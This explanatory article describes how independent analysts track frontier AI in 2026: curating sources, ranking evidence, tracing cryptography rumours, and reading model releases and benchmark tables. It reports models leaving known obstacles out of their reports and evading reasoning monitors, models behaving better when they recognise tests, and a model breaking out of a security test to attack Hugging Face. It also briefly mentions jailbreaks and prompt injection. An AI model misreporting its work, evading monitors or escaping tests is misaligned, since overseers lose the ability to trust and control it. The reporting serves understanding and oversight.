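# Tracking AI developments full-time as an independent analyst: methods, sources and limits

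## What an independent AI analyst does

An independent AI analyst follows and judges the progress of artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it, without access to their internal systems or data. Some analysts work alone and make their living from a newsletter, while others belong to research institutes or small testing firms. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which in late 2026 come mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They read what these companies publish, try out their products, and tell readers how far to trust the companies' claims.

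### A working week

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is one of the best-known full-time independent AI analysts. He began the week of Friday 27 November to Thursday 3 December 2026 with a verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. In *AI #195* (2026), his weekly issue of 19 November, he had written that he would wait to judge the model until people had spent some time with it. His verdict, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), drew on what those people told him. Most of them disliked Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted.

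On Saturday he published *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), about four outside organisations that OpenAI had agreed to let in to examine its models. He had meant to post it the Monday before. His post on a measure of progress that OpenAI had proposed also came out later than he had promised. He also published a monthly roundup of news outside AI and some advice on charitable giving. On Thursday he published the weekly issue, *AI #197* (2026), which had at least twenty sections, including one on AI agents that shop on Black Friday and one on Taylor Swift's copyright fight. He opened it by telling readers that he was back on "the full seven-day schedule" and still behind. He put off covering a major cryptography announcement until the situation was clearer, and a paper from the Center for AI Safety until the following week. His Friday essay, *Being Against Handoverism* (2026),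 came out on time.

In the first half of April 2026, Mowshowitz published eleven posts totaling about 97,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Readers use such work mainly to save themselves from reading everything on their own. *A lot is happening. How do you keep on top of things?* describes the routine of one reader, who takes in Mowshowitz's newsletter about once a week and gets through only a fifth of the items that reach the reading inbox. In *AI #196* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked his audience for trusting him to "curate and bring this information" to them.

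Readers also act on the analyst's work. In the issue of 3 December he told readers to upgrade their cryptography, and mentioned that he still mostly uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rather than Astra. Some donors follow his advice on where to give. In November, as he announced in *AI #194* (2026), he gave a talk at a conference in Washington on keeping up with AI with limited time. Businesses tend to want something narrower, such as which model does a given job well enough at the lowest price.

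### What there is to read and test

Most of the raw material becomes available when a company releases a model. The company opens the model to customers, usually also through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send it prompts. It also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for GPT-6.2 covers biological and cyber threats, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the safeguards). Much of any system card is routine. Mowshowitz explained in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he tries to skip whatever looks exactly as expected and write about what is new and important.

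The company also publishes benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score is self-reported if the model's maker measured and published it. Every score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around the model, which sets the prompts, the tools the model may use, the number of retries, and the limits on time and text. A correct answer counts as wrong if the harness doesn't recognise its format.

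Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave an example of how developers can choose a testing method that favors their own model in an interview for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Google wanted its Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and got the score it wanted by using a special prompting method that included worked examples of reasoning. The score was not false, but most people misunderstood what it measured.

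Some companies go further and release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. An analyst can study the internals of such a model without asking permission, and the company cannot withdraw or change the analyst's copy. The strongest models are not open-weight. Outsiders test them by sending prompts to the company's computers, and have to infer the rest from the answers.

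### Three levels of access

Unlike a company's own researchers, an independent analyst lacks the training data, the failed experiments and the models still in development. How much is missing depends on the analyst's level of access, and almost all analysts have only public material. That includes everything the companies publish, what journalists and courts reveal, and what the analyst can measure on a model open to any paying customer.

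A smaller group gets early access, which means a company lets them try a model before its public release. These testers can have results ready on release day, but they depend on the company, which chooses who gets access. The model they test through a private connection may also differ from the one customers later get. Hill-Smith raised this risk himself, and his firm counters it by also testing through accounts the companies cannot recognise. People without early access may be unable to check the published results. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place in Artificial Analysis's composite index (one number that combines the results of several benchmarks). The public could not use the model, as Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192* (2026).

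Organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour long worked at this level too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outsiders usually got the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, considers that too late. Some of the most serious risks can arise during internal deployment, when a company uses the model in its own work. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by prompting the model.

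An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to non-public systems and data. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff saw performance data for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

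That work shows fairly precisely what an analyst with only public material misses. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company granted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible but gave readers a different impression from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

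Embedding has so far given assessors much less access than employees have. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is sending six people for four months. Transluce gets six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results on such models, and that OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce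 writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and compared it with the pledge of full employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made on 12 September.

Embedded evaluators see internal data, so they are not strictly independent analysts. But their reports, with redactions, join the public documents that everyone else works from.

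### How the trade grew

The oldest regular publications in the field date from 2016 to 2018. In 2016 Jack Clark started *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter in which he picks a few papers or events and explains why they matter. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and still writes the newsletter, so it is still useful but no longer independent. The AI Index, which grew out of a Stanford University project, first appeared in 2017 and collects data on research, investment and policy. The State of AI Report, edited by the investor Nathan Benaich, followed in 2018 and covers research, business, geopolitics and safety. Both reports are annual, which was a sensible interval when they began.

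Epoch AI, a data institute founded in 2022, keeps long-running datasets on subjects such as the computing power used in training. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index of model ability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 now has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", so a developer is using an outside organization's measure in its own documentation.

The trade changed after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Mowshowitz, whose numbered weekly issues go back to early 2023, is a chronicler who tries to cover everything important as it happens. Simon Willison, a programmer, is the best example of a hands-on tester. He runs models himself and writes down what they did, and has asked many of them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. His list of recent articles for November 2026 includes one on running the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. His yearly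 summaries, collected in *LLMs annual review*, give an idea of how the workload grew. They ran to just under 3,000 words for 2023, about 7,500 for 2024 and 8,300 for 2025. For a conference talk between these summaries, he planned to cover a year but cut it to six months because too much had happened.

Artificial Analysis began as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers and found that he had to choose a model for each part of it, but that nobody independent was measuring quality, speed and cost together. He and George Cameron put their comparisons online in January 2024. They say the early tests cost hundreds of dollars in total. Two years later the company had just over 20 staff.

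The host of the Latent Space interview called the firm the presumptive new Gartner of AI, and Cameron immediately replied, "you can't pay us for better results". Gartner, founded in 1979, is the largest of the firms that advise businesses on buying information technology. Its best-known product, the Magic Quadrant, charts the vendors in a market by completeness of vision and ability to execute. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who studied this industry for years, argue in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) that analysts' categories and rankings influence which products buyers consider, and that vendors adapt to them.

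AI analysts have the same effect on what they observe. Hill-Smith concedes that developers aim for whatever a prominent benchmark measures, so scores can rise without a matching rise in general ability. He sees no remedy except to keep building new tests. AI analysts differ from the older trade in the evidence they use, though. A Gartner analyst judging a large business system relies heavily on vendor briefings and the experience of clients who have installed it, while an AI analyst can often try the product within the hour for a few dollars. It is harder to assess things that are not for sale, such as how fast a company's research is going or what its next model can do.

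### Ranking the evidence

An outsider can sort the available evidence by how much of it a reader has to take on trust. From weakest to strongest:

1. A bare statement from a company. When GPT-6.2 came out, Altman called the models "very token-efficient", meaning that they need little text to reach an answer, and attached no figure.
2. A developer disclosure with a stated method, such as a self-reported score in a system card. The company chose the test and the harness, but others can look for flaws in the choice. A filing with a securities regulator belongs near the top of this group, because false statements in it carry legal penalties.
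3. The finding of an embedded evaluator who has seen internal data that the reader cannot see.
4. An outside measurement on the model that the public can buy. Artificial Analysis repeats its tests until it is 95% confident of its index to within about one point. Anyone with the money can run a similar test, as long as the company keeps the same model on sale.
5. A result that anyone can reproduce from public materials.

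Leaks have no fixed place in this order, because a document that two news organisations have obtained separately deserves more weight than a remark from one unnamed employee. The order also doesn't reflect importance. For example, no public test could have shown how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The best available estimate is METR's redacted one, about twice the earlier pace, though Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

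A claim can go from tentative to accepted in days. On 21 November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned "a claimed Lean proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's Claude had helped to find the proof. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. By the 26th Mowshowitz was reporting the hypothesis as proved, and Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anyone can run the checker on the proof, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Anthropic.

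An analyst who reproduces a number still has to work out what it means. Also in November, researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, had edited 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and raised its score on a 500-question mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that somebody else then ran the unedited model, which took only the public weights and a computer. The original test had used a "thinking" mode in which Qwen repeated itself until it ran out of room on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, which is the default, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%. On a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. The 48.1% held up, but most of the gain had come from fixing a fault that a user could avoid by keeping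 the default setting.

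## Choosing sources and tracing claims to their origin

Each day, an analyst usually collects whatever has come in since the day before, discards most of it, traces each remaining claim to whoever made it first, checks it there, and then writes. Discarding comes early because it is quick, while tracing and checking a single claim can take hours. Careless tracing can lead an analyst to mistake five reports of one company's announcement for five independent confirmations of it, an error that is harder to notice than a story missed through poor collection.

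### Collecting

In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution interview that the podcaster Nathan Labenz recorded on 4 August 2026, Mowshowitz said he keeps a list of roughly 500 accounts on X and reads what they post and repost. He almost never opens "For You", X's algorithmic feed. When someone on the list points to a paper or a stranger's post, he reads it, and he occasionally searches for more. He sometimes misses things, but expects anything important to reach at least one of the 500.

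Mowshowitz also uses the list to decide what he must read despite not wanting to. He dislikes the posts of David Sacks, the investor whom Donald Trump made his adviser on AI, and lets himself ignore them until somebody on the list brings one up. Then he must judge whether it contains news. This works only because the list includes people who disagree with him. However, 500 people who follow the same field largely read one another, so a mistake that most of them share will look like common knowledge.

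X is good for finding leads, but the evidence is usually somewhere else. These are the main kinds of source and the trouble each tends to cause:

| Source | Good for | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Company pages | Exact wording, dates and prices; release documents | The company decides what to measure and what to leave out |
| Papers | The method, the set-up and the limits of a result | Many come from the company whose product they describe, and few readers get past the abstract |
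| Code repositories | Running the thing oneself; a dated history of changes | The public code may differ from what the company ran |
| X accounts | Speed, and experts' first reactions | Jokes, guesses and findings look alike |
| Newsletters | Selection, context and links to the originals | They come out later, and some writers have ties to the companies |
| Trade press | Questions to companies, comments from outside experts | Short articles often rewrite an announcement and lose its qualifications |
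| Leaks to reporters | Facts that a company would not publish | Readers cannot see the document or judge the leaker's motive |
| Chinese-language sources | The earliest accounts of Chinese models | English versions may all repeat one bad translation |

Several leading open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, come from China, so an analyst who reads only English gets much of the news about them second-hand. Machine translation is good enough for deciding whether a Chinese page matters, but the numbers need checking. Chinese writers count large amounts in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), and a careless translator can turn 30亿, which is three billion, into 30 billion.

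### Discarding

A writer who runs a smaller AI newsletter recommends 38 sources to people who want to keep up with the field. The writer spends several hours a day on this and advises others not to do the same unless they also write a newsletter. Mowshowitz, one of the 38, published about 6,500 words a day in April 2026, which alone take nearly half an hour to read.

Steve Newman, a programmer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, now runs the Golden Gate Institute for AI and writes the newsletter *Second Thoughts*. He receives about 50 newsletters, blog posts and similar items a day. In Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, he showed Labenz the software he built in his spare time to manage them. One program gives the full text of each newsletter or podcast transcript to a language model, which writes a summary at two levels of detail. Newman skims the summaries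 every morning to decide what to read. At about ten seconds per paragraph, 50 items take him a little over eight minutes.

Newman calls the design "the dumbest possible thing". The program has no record of what he has already read. Its instructions are to look for new ideas, but the model can only judge novelty against its training data, so it may label an idea as new when Newman has seen it ten times that week. He planned to fix this but found he didn't need to, because he remembers what he has read.

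Newman's "attention firewall" deals with interruptions. He gets a few hundred emails and chat messages a day and used to check about five apps in rotation, perhaps 30 times a day, in case something was urgent. Now a model sorts the messages using a one-page set of rules, which he has extended as exceptions came up, and the urgent ones appear on a second screen. He doesn't let the software answer messages or act on them, partly because a stranger's message can contain instructions that hijack the model reading it.

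Newman uses a model for the first round of filtering, whereas Mowshowitz relies on people. Mowshowitz suspects that doing both would be inefficient, because a model searching X would mostly return posts he had already seen. He can imagine a model that filtered out everything he had already read, but doubts that it would add much. Newman's method is probably easier to start with for someone who doesn't have a well-chosen list of sources. It is safe as long as the analyst uses the summary only to decide what to read. An analyst who quotes from the summary is relying on a secondhand account, often of a source that was itself secondhand.

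### Counting reports that share a source

After sifting, an analyst usually still has several reports of the same story. They count as separate evidence only if they are independent, meaning that one reporter's mistake doesn't make the others' more likely. Suppose that each report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one report multiplies the odds on the claim by 3, and five independent reports multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. If all five retell the same press release, the odds rise only by a factor of 3, because the four later reports would have appeared whether the release was true or not.

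An analyst who makes the common-source error, counting retellings of one report as independent reports, can become nearly certain of a claim that is probably false. Suppose the analyst first gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report triples the odds. Five independent reports bring the odds to 243 to 9, a chance of 96%. Five retellings of one report triple the odds only once, to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. Most real cases lie in between. If the five reports go back to two separate sources, the odds rise ninefold and the chance is 50%.

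Retellings of a single source are often easy to recognize. They contain the same quotation and rounded figures, appear within hours of one another, and their links lead to the same page. A common source is harder to detect when the stories are based on leaks, because two reporters may have spoken to the same unnamed employee without either knowing it.

A rumour at the end of November 2026 shows how quickly apparent confirmations pile up. An AI company, people said, had broken RSA-2048. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting data and signing it digitally, and 2048 is the length of the key in bits. By Monday 30 November there seemed to be four pieces of evidence, which Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, put together:

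- An Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a statement that a group of cryptographers had yet to publish.
- Elon Musk had heard the rumour "from a few people".
- Germany's information security agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048.
- Unnamed sources had told Reuters that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers.

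Musk was repeating the rumour and the German agency was looking into it, so neither made it more likely to be true. The Reuters sources were talking about a different kind of encryption. The only remaining evidence was a link to an empty page. Tangermann's article nevertheless appeared under a headline in which the German agency warned that RSA "may have been cracked".

### Tracing a claim about RSA

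An earlier RSA story, from the first half of the month, had supporting documents. Google DeepMind's AI agents had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an old length that the US standards agency NIST no longer allows for new signatures. The aggregator Digg listed the story as AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in "legacy 1024-bit RSA". Someone who read only that listing would have learned little more than that DeepMind had announced something.

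The next source back is the trade press. The headline and summary of Kovacs (2026), *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, report that one finding makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys, which means recovering the secret prime numbers behind them. They add that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, but they include no figures and don't indicate whether anyone had tried the methods.

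WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), on a Dutch AI news site, dates from 6 November, the day of the announcement. It names the two DeepMind researchers who led the work and the two academic cryptographers who joined them, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, and mentions in its first sentence that humans guided the agents. It also has three figures:

- The agents reproduced an earlier academic result on a test key with 3.5 times less computing.
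- When an attacker controls only a short part of the signed data, a new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one.
- When an attacker wants to factor many keys, another new method cuts the average cost of each additional key about 30-fold.

WATTBA makes clear that the 1,600 was calculated and has never been measured, but it doesn't mention that the same is true of the 30.

The fullest retelling, Antipov's (2026) *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* ("Four billion queries for one forgery. AI tested the limits of RSA"), came out in Russian on 10 November and links to two papers on DeepMind's server, one for each finding. The attack on signatures requires a signing device that accepts data chosen by the attacker. After about four billion requests, the attacker can forge a signature without learning the secret key. Another group had done this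 in September 2026, over five months, with the equivalent of one processor core working for 1,380 years. DeepMind's agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and finished in under four days, using 391 core-years of computing.

Antipov also explains that the saving came mainly from better code and a better-organised computation, which the other retellings omit. DeepMind used the same key and algorithm as the September group, but its test was somewhat easier to set up. The September group attacked a real hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them, while DeepMind used a software imitation and a test problem known in advance. As for the two larger figures, nobody has run the 1,600-fold method on keys of a realistic size, and nobody has implemented the 30-fold method. Preparing the 30-fold method takes about as much work as breaking one key, so it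 helps only an attacker with many keys to break.

DeepMind's agents did not discover that such forgeries were possible, because the September attack had already been in the news. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* described it as practical against 1,024-bit keys. Apart from the lower cost, the new finding about signatures concerned padding, the fixed data that many standards add to a message before signing. Cryptographers knew that padding makes forgery harder, but not by how much. It stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block, or 65 bytes out of 128 in one common format. TechSpot's summary also mentions that the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. The November assurance that longer keys remain safe is compatible with that, since an attack can become easier and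 still be far from practical, but a reader who saw only the assurance would not have learned that the estimates had dropped.

A late and detailed retelling can also have gaps. Antipov gives the researchers' institutions but not their names, and doesn't mention the human guidance. An analyst who relied on him alone might have credited the agents with more independence than they had.

An analyst can check some of the figures with simple arithmetic. Dividing 1,380 by 391 gives 3.5, as it should. Antipov says factoring the test key directly would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. The forgery therefore took less than 0.08% of that, which agrees with the "less than a thousandth" in WATTBA. Checks like these catch copying errors and misplaced zeros, but they cannot confirm DeepMind's measurements, because both sites took their figures from DeepMind.

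The claims originate in the two papers, and the analyst should read their methods and limitations before repeating any number. The retellings are enough to establish that DeepMind announced the work, but together they count as only one source for the size of the two theoretical gains. If the analyst can't find a first-hand source, a claim deserves only as much confidence as its earliest retelling, and the analyst should name that retelling so that readers can see how weak the evidence is. For the DeepMind work, a fair one-sentence summary would be that DeepMind's agents, with human guidance, repeated a September attack on a 1,024-bit key at 28% of the computing cost, and that the team described two further methods that nobody has yet run at full scale.

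### Checking and writing with AI models

Mowshowitz uses AI models to digest papers, answer questions about policy documents and long statements, and help him find out whether a surprising claim is serious or a joke. By August 2026 he was also giving most finished posts to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and asking for a list of typos, conceptual errors, facts to check, weak or missing passages, and points on which the model disagreed. Earlier models weren't good enough for him to bother with this.

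He tried OpenAI's Sol for the same job and dropped it. Sol would flag an error in a post with 99% stated confidence, and at least half the time it was wrong. He thought better instructions might have helped, but sorting through a second list of complaints wasn't worth the time. An analyst has to check each false alarm, and Sol's stated confidence didn't help him decide which ones to skip.

Labenz said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that he had begun letting a model read the posts he had liked on X, so that it would know about recent events when it reviewed his writing. Mowshowitz called the idea "potentially genius" but warned against taking it too far. Labenz had coined "OpenFace" for an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and attacked the website Hugging Face, and Fable had told him that there was no such thing. Mowshowitz considered that complaint useful,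 because if a well-read model can't work out a reference, the average reader won't either. A model that has read everything the writer has read no longer notices such gaps. It also can no longer form an independent opinion, which is a large part of the reason for asking it.

A less informed model can be tiresome to use. Mowshowitz has repeatedly had to tell Fable that Musk's AI company xAI has merged with SpaceX, but he considers this an acceptable drawback.

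His warning also applies to fact-checking. A model that searches the web for the DeepMind story will find several retellings, and it may report their agreement as confirmation. The analyst learns more by asking the model for the earliest page that contains a particular number and then opening that page.

Mowshowitz does not let AI draft anything. He doesn't think a model could reproduce his style, and he would write the posts himself even if it could, because "the writing is how you think". In the RSA case, for instance, an analyst choosing between "found a weakness" and "made a known attack cheaper" needs to know which happened.

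### Speed against checking

The AI review takes Mowshowitz about half an hour, half of it waiting for the model and half making the changes. In the week before the interview, he skipped it for one post because being early mattered more, and he was happy with that decision afterwards. If events move on during the half-hour, the post needs more edits and another review. This can repeat, and the post may never come out.

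How useful it is to wait depends on what there is to check. DeepMind published its papers along with its announcement, so an analyst could have found out on the first day that nobody had tested the 30-fold saving. For the RSA-2048 rumour, there was no document to check on 30 November, and more searching would only have turned up more people repeating it, so it was better to wait.

The wait lasted until Saturday 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems on which encryption relies. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses were unrelated to another Anthropic discovery about encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs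 in Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, Mowshowitz concluded that nobody had "cracked" encryption, as far as anyone could tell, and that much of the early talk looked like a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had only predicted that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". But the companies did have unpublished discoveries, so an analyst who had dismissed the story on 30 November for lack of evidence would also have been wrong.

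Mowshowitz had dealt with the uncertainty by giving his advice first and his explanation later. On 3 December he advised upgrading cryptography, which was sound whether or not the rumour was true, since British and American authorities already wanted the switch to quantum-resistant encryption finished by the start of 2031. He explained what the companies had found two days later, when there was a statement to check his account against.

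## Reading a model release on the first day

When a company releases a new model, readers want a verdict within hours. An analyst can't study every document closely in that time, but can reach a sound first judgement by reading the parts in this order, with one question for each:

1. The announcement: what does the company claim, and compared with which models?
2. The footnotes: under what conditions did it get those results?
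3. The system card: what did the company find that it would not advertise?
4. The API documentation: can customers buy the model that the company tested, with the same settings?
5. The prices: what does a finished task cost?

The analyst reads the footnotes early because they take a few minutes and can change the meaning of a headline number. The system card takes much longer. Mowshowitz published his reading of the GPT-6.2 card four days after the release. On the first day, a system card's opening summary and risk ratings are enough.

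### GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026

OpenAI released Astra together with Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the main claim was that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies charge by the token. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises the results:

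- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor from September, and 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.
- On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, it beat its predecessor by 9 points.
- On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, it passed more than twice as many tasks as Fable 5.2.

These figures are all differences or ratios, but a reader can convert some of them back into scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement, lists the predecessor at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. If those scores still stood in November, the new model reached about 64.5% and 73.6%, and Fable 5.2 had about 59.0% on Agents' Last Exam. The legal result can't be converted this way, because "more than double" could mean a rise from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%.

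OpenAI also noted that Fable's result on Agents' Last Exam excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced the main one. The effect of leaving them out depends on the size of the test. If the test had 100 tasks, Fable passed about 54 of the 91 that counted, and its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 63%, which would put Astra's lead between 2 and 11 points. If the test had 1,000 tasks, the nine would change Fable's score by less than a point.

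OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day. OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Astra is its first publicly released model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz lists the less welcome findings from the card's opening summary. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Mowshowitz took the similar scores as a sign that alignment had worsened, because a model that recognises tests can behave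 better in them than elsewhere.

The prices were public at once. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reported that Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor and the same as Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra beat Fable on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, which is puzzling because their token prices are the same. The difference must come from Fable processing far more text, or from Astra having much more of its input cached, meaning text that it has already processed and that is cheaper to reuse. The amount of text depends on the harness and on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. In Willison's pelican test, one drawing by Astra cost 11.55 cents at "high" effort and 88.71 cents at "max". An analyst should find out which settings produced the 5% figure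 before repeating it.

OpenAI also claimed that Astra beat its predecessor on the same test at less than a third of the cost. The price cut alone would lower the cost only to 80% of the predecessor's, so, leaving cached text aside, Astra must also have used at least 58% fewer tokens. In the legal tests, the software company Harvey measured a 34.5% drop in output tokens. Combined with the lower price, that makes output about half as expensive. The saving is real, but its size evidently varies a lot from task to task.

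Outside measurements were available on the same day. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Astra five points above its predecessor and second overall, behind Fable 5.2. It confirmed Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench-Science but found Fable ahead in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. Newsroom America's summary has two comparisons with Fable, and Astra wins both, so someone who read only that summary could easily have taken Astra for the best model overall.

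Even the 5-point gain is easy to miscalculate. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index in September but 57 in November, level with GPT-6.2 Sol, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between. Someone who subtracted the September figure from Astra's new score of about 62 would have found a gain of about one point.

By that evening, an outsider could say that Astra was better and cheaper than its predecessor, led on some scientific tests and ranked second overall. OpenAI's own tests also suggested that it was harder to monitor than the earlier model. It was not yet clear how much cheaper than Fable it would be in ordinary work, or whether people would like using it.

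### How a true table can mislead

The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra is good practice material because OpenAI put 40 rows of results and 17 footnotes on one page. A hasty reader can draw several wrong conclusions from the page even if every score is accurate.

The choice of rivals in a release's tables can mislead readers. OpenAI's tables have columns for four models from other companies, but 13 of the 40 rows contain no score for any of them. Fable 5.1, which had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, appears in only 17 rows, and Astra beats it in 15 of them. OpenAI gives a reasonable explanation for some of the blanks in a footnote, which says it left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. It gives no reason for the blank next to Fable 5.1 on a coding index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking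 GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70 points, against 67 for Astra. That report was published the same day as the release, so the blank may be due only to timing.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", which is a stronger claim than its results table supports. Astra leads in three of the table's six coding rows and narrowly trails in the other three. One of its wins is on an internal OpenAI test that outsiders cannot repeat, and another is by 0.3 points. On FrontierCode, one of the tests where it trails, OpenAI had given it an extra instruction to write clean code that fits the existing project. OpenAI deserves credit for printing the losses, including Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, where Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

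Different test settings can produce larger score gaps than different models. OpenAI's headline score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, was 99.9%. An EconoTimes article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results (2026) reports that the foundation behind the test recorded 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's software. OpenAI disclosed the change in a footnote and said that it was not aimed at this test, but the table compares the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. In kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, a forum thread about the release, one commenter quoted an estimate that Sol would reach about 30% with the adapted harness. Astra is far ahead either way, but the fair comparison is 99.9% with about 30% on the adapted harness, or 62.7% with 7.8% on the standard one.

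OpenAI also reported each score as "the maximum at any effort". The best of several results tends to be slightly inflated by chance. If five effort settings were equally good and each result had an independent chance error of one point, the best of the five would be 1.2 points too high on average. A rival with only one published result would not get this advantage. The cheapest setting is also rarely the best-scoring one, so a reader should check that a score and the cost quoted with it come from the same setting.

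Scores for rival models come from several places. In the September table, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on a medical test, took their scores on a computer-use test from the benchmark's official leaderboard, and used results with Anthropic's modifications for an engineering-design test. In two rows, the scores under "Fable" belong to Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI explains each choice, and each is defensible, but the numbers in a single column were not all measured the same way.

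Tests dropped since the last release are harder to notice because they leave no blank cell. OpenAI advertised a "step change in professional work" but, as EconoTimes points out, gave no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Comparing the new list of tests with the previous one reveals such omissions. The comparison should include version numbers. OpenAI used FrontierCode 1.1 in September and 2.0 in November, so a reader should not subtract one score from the other.

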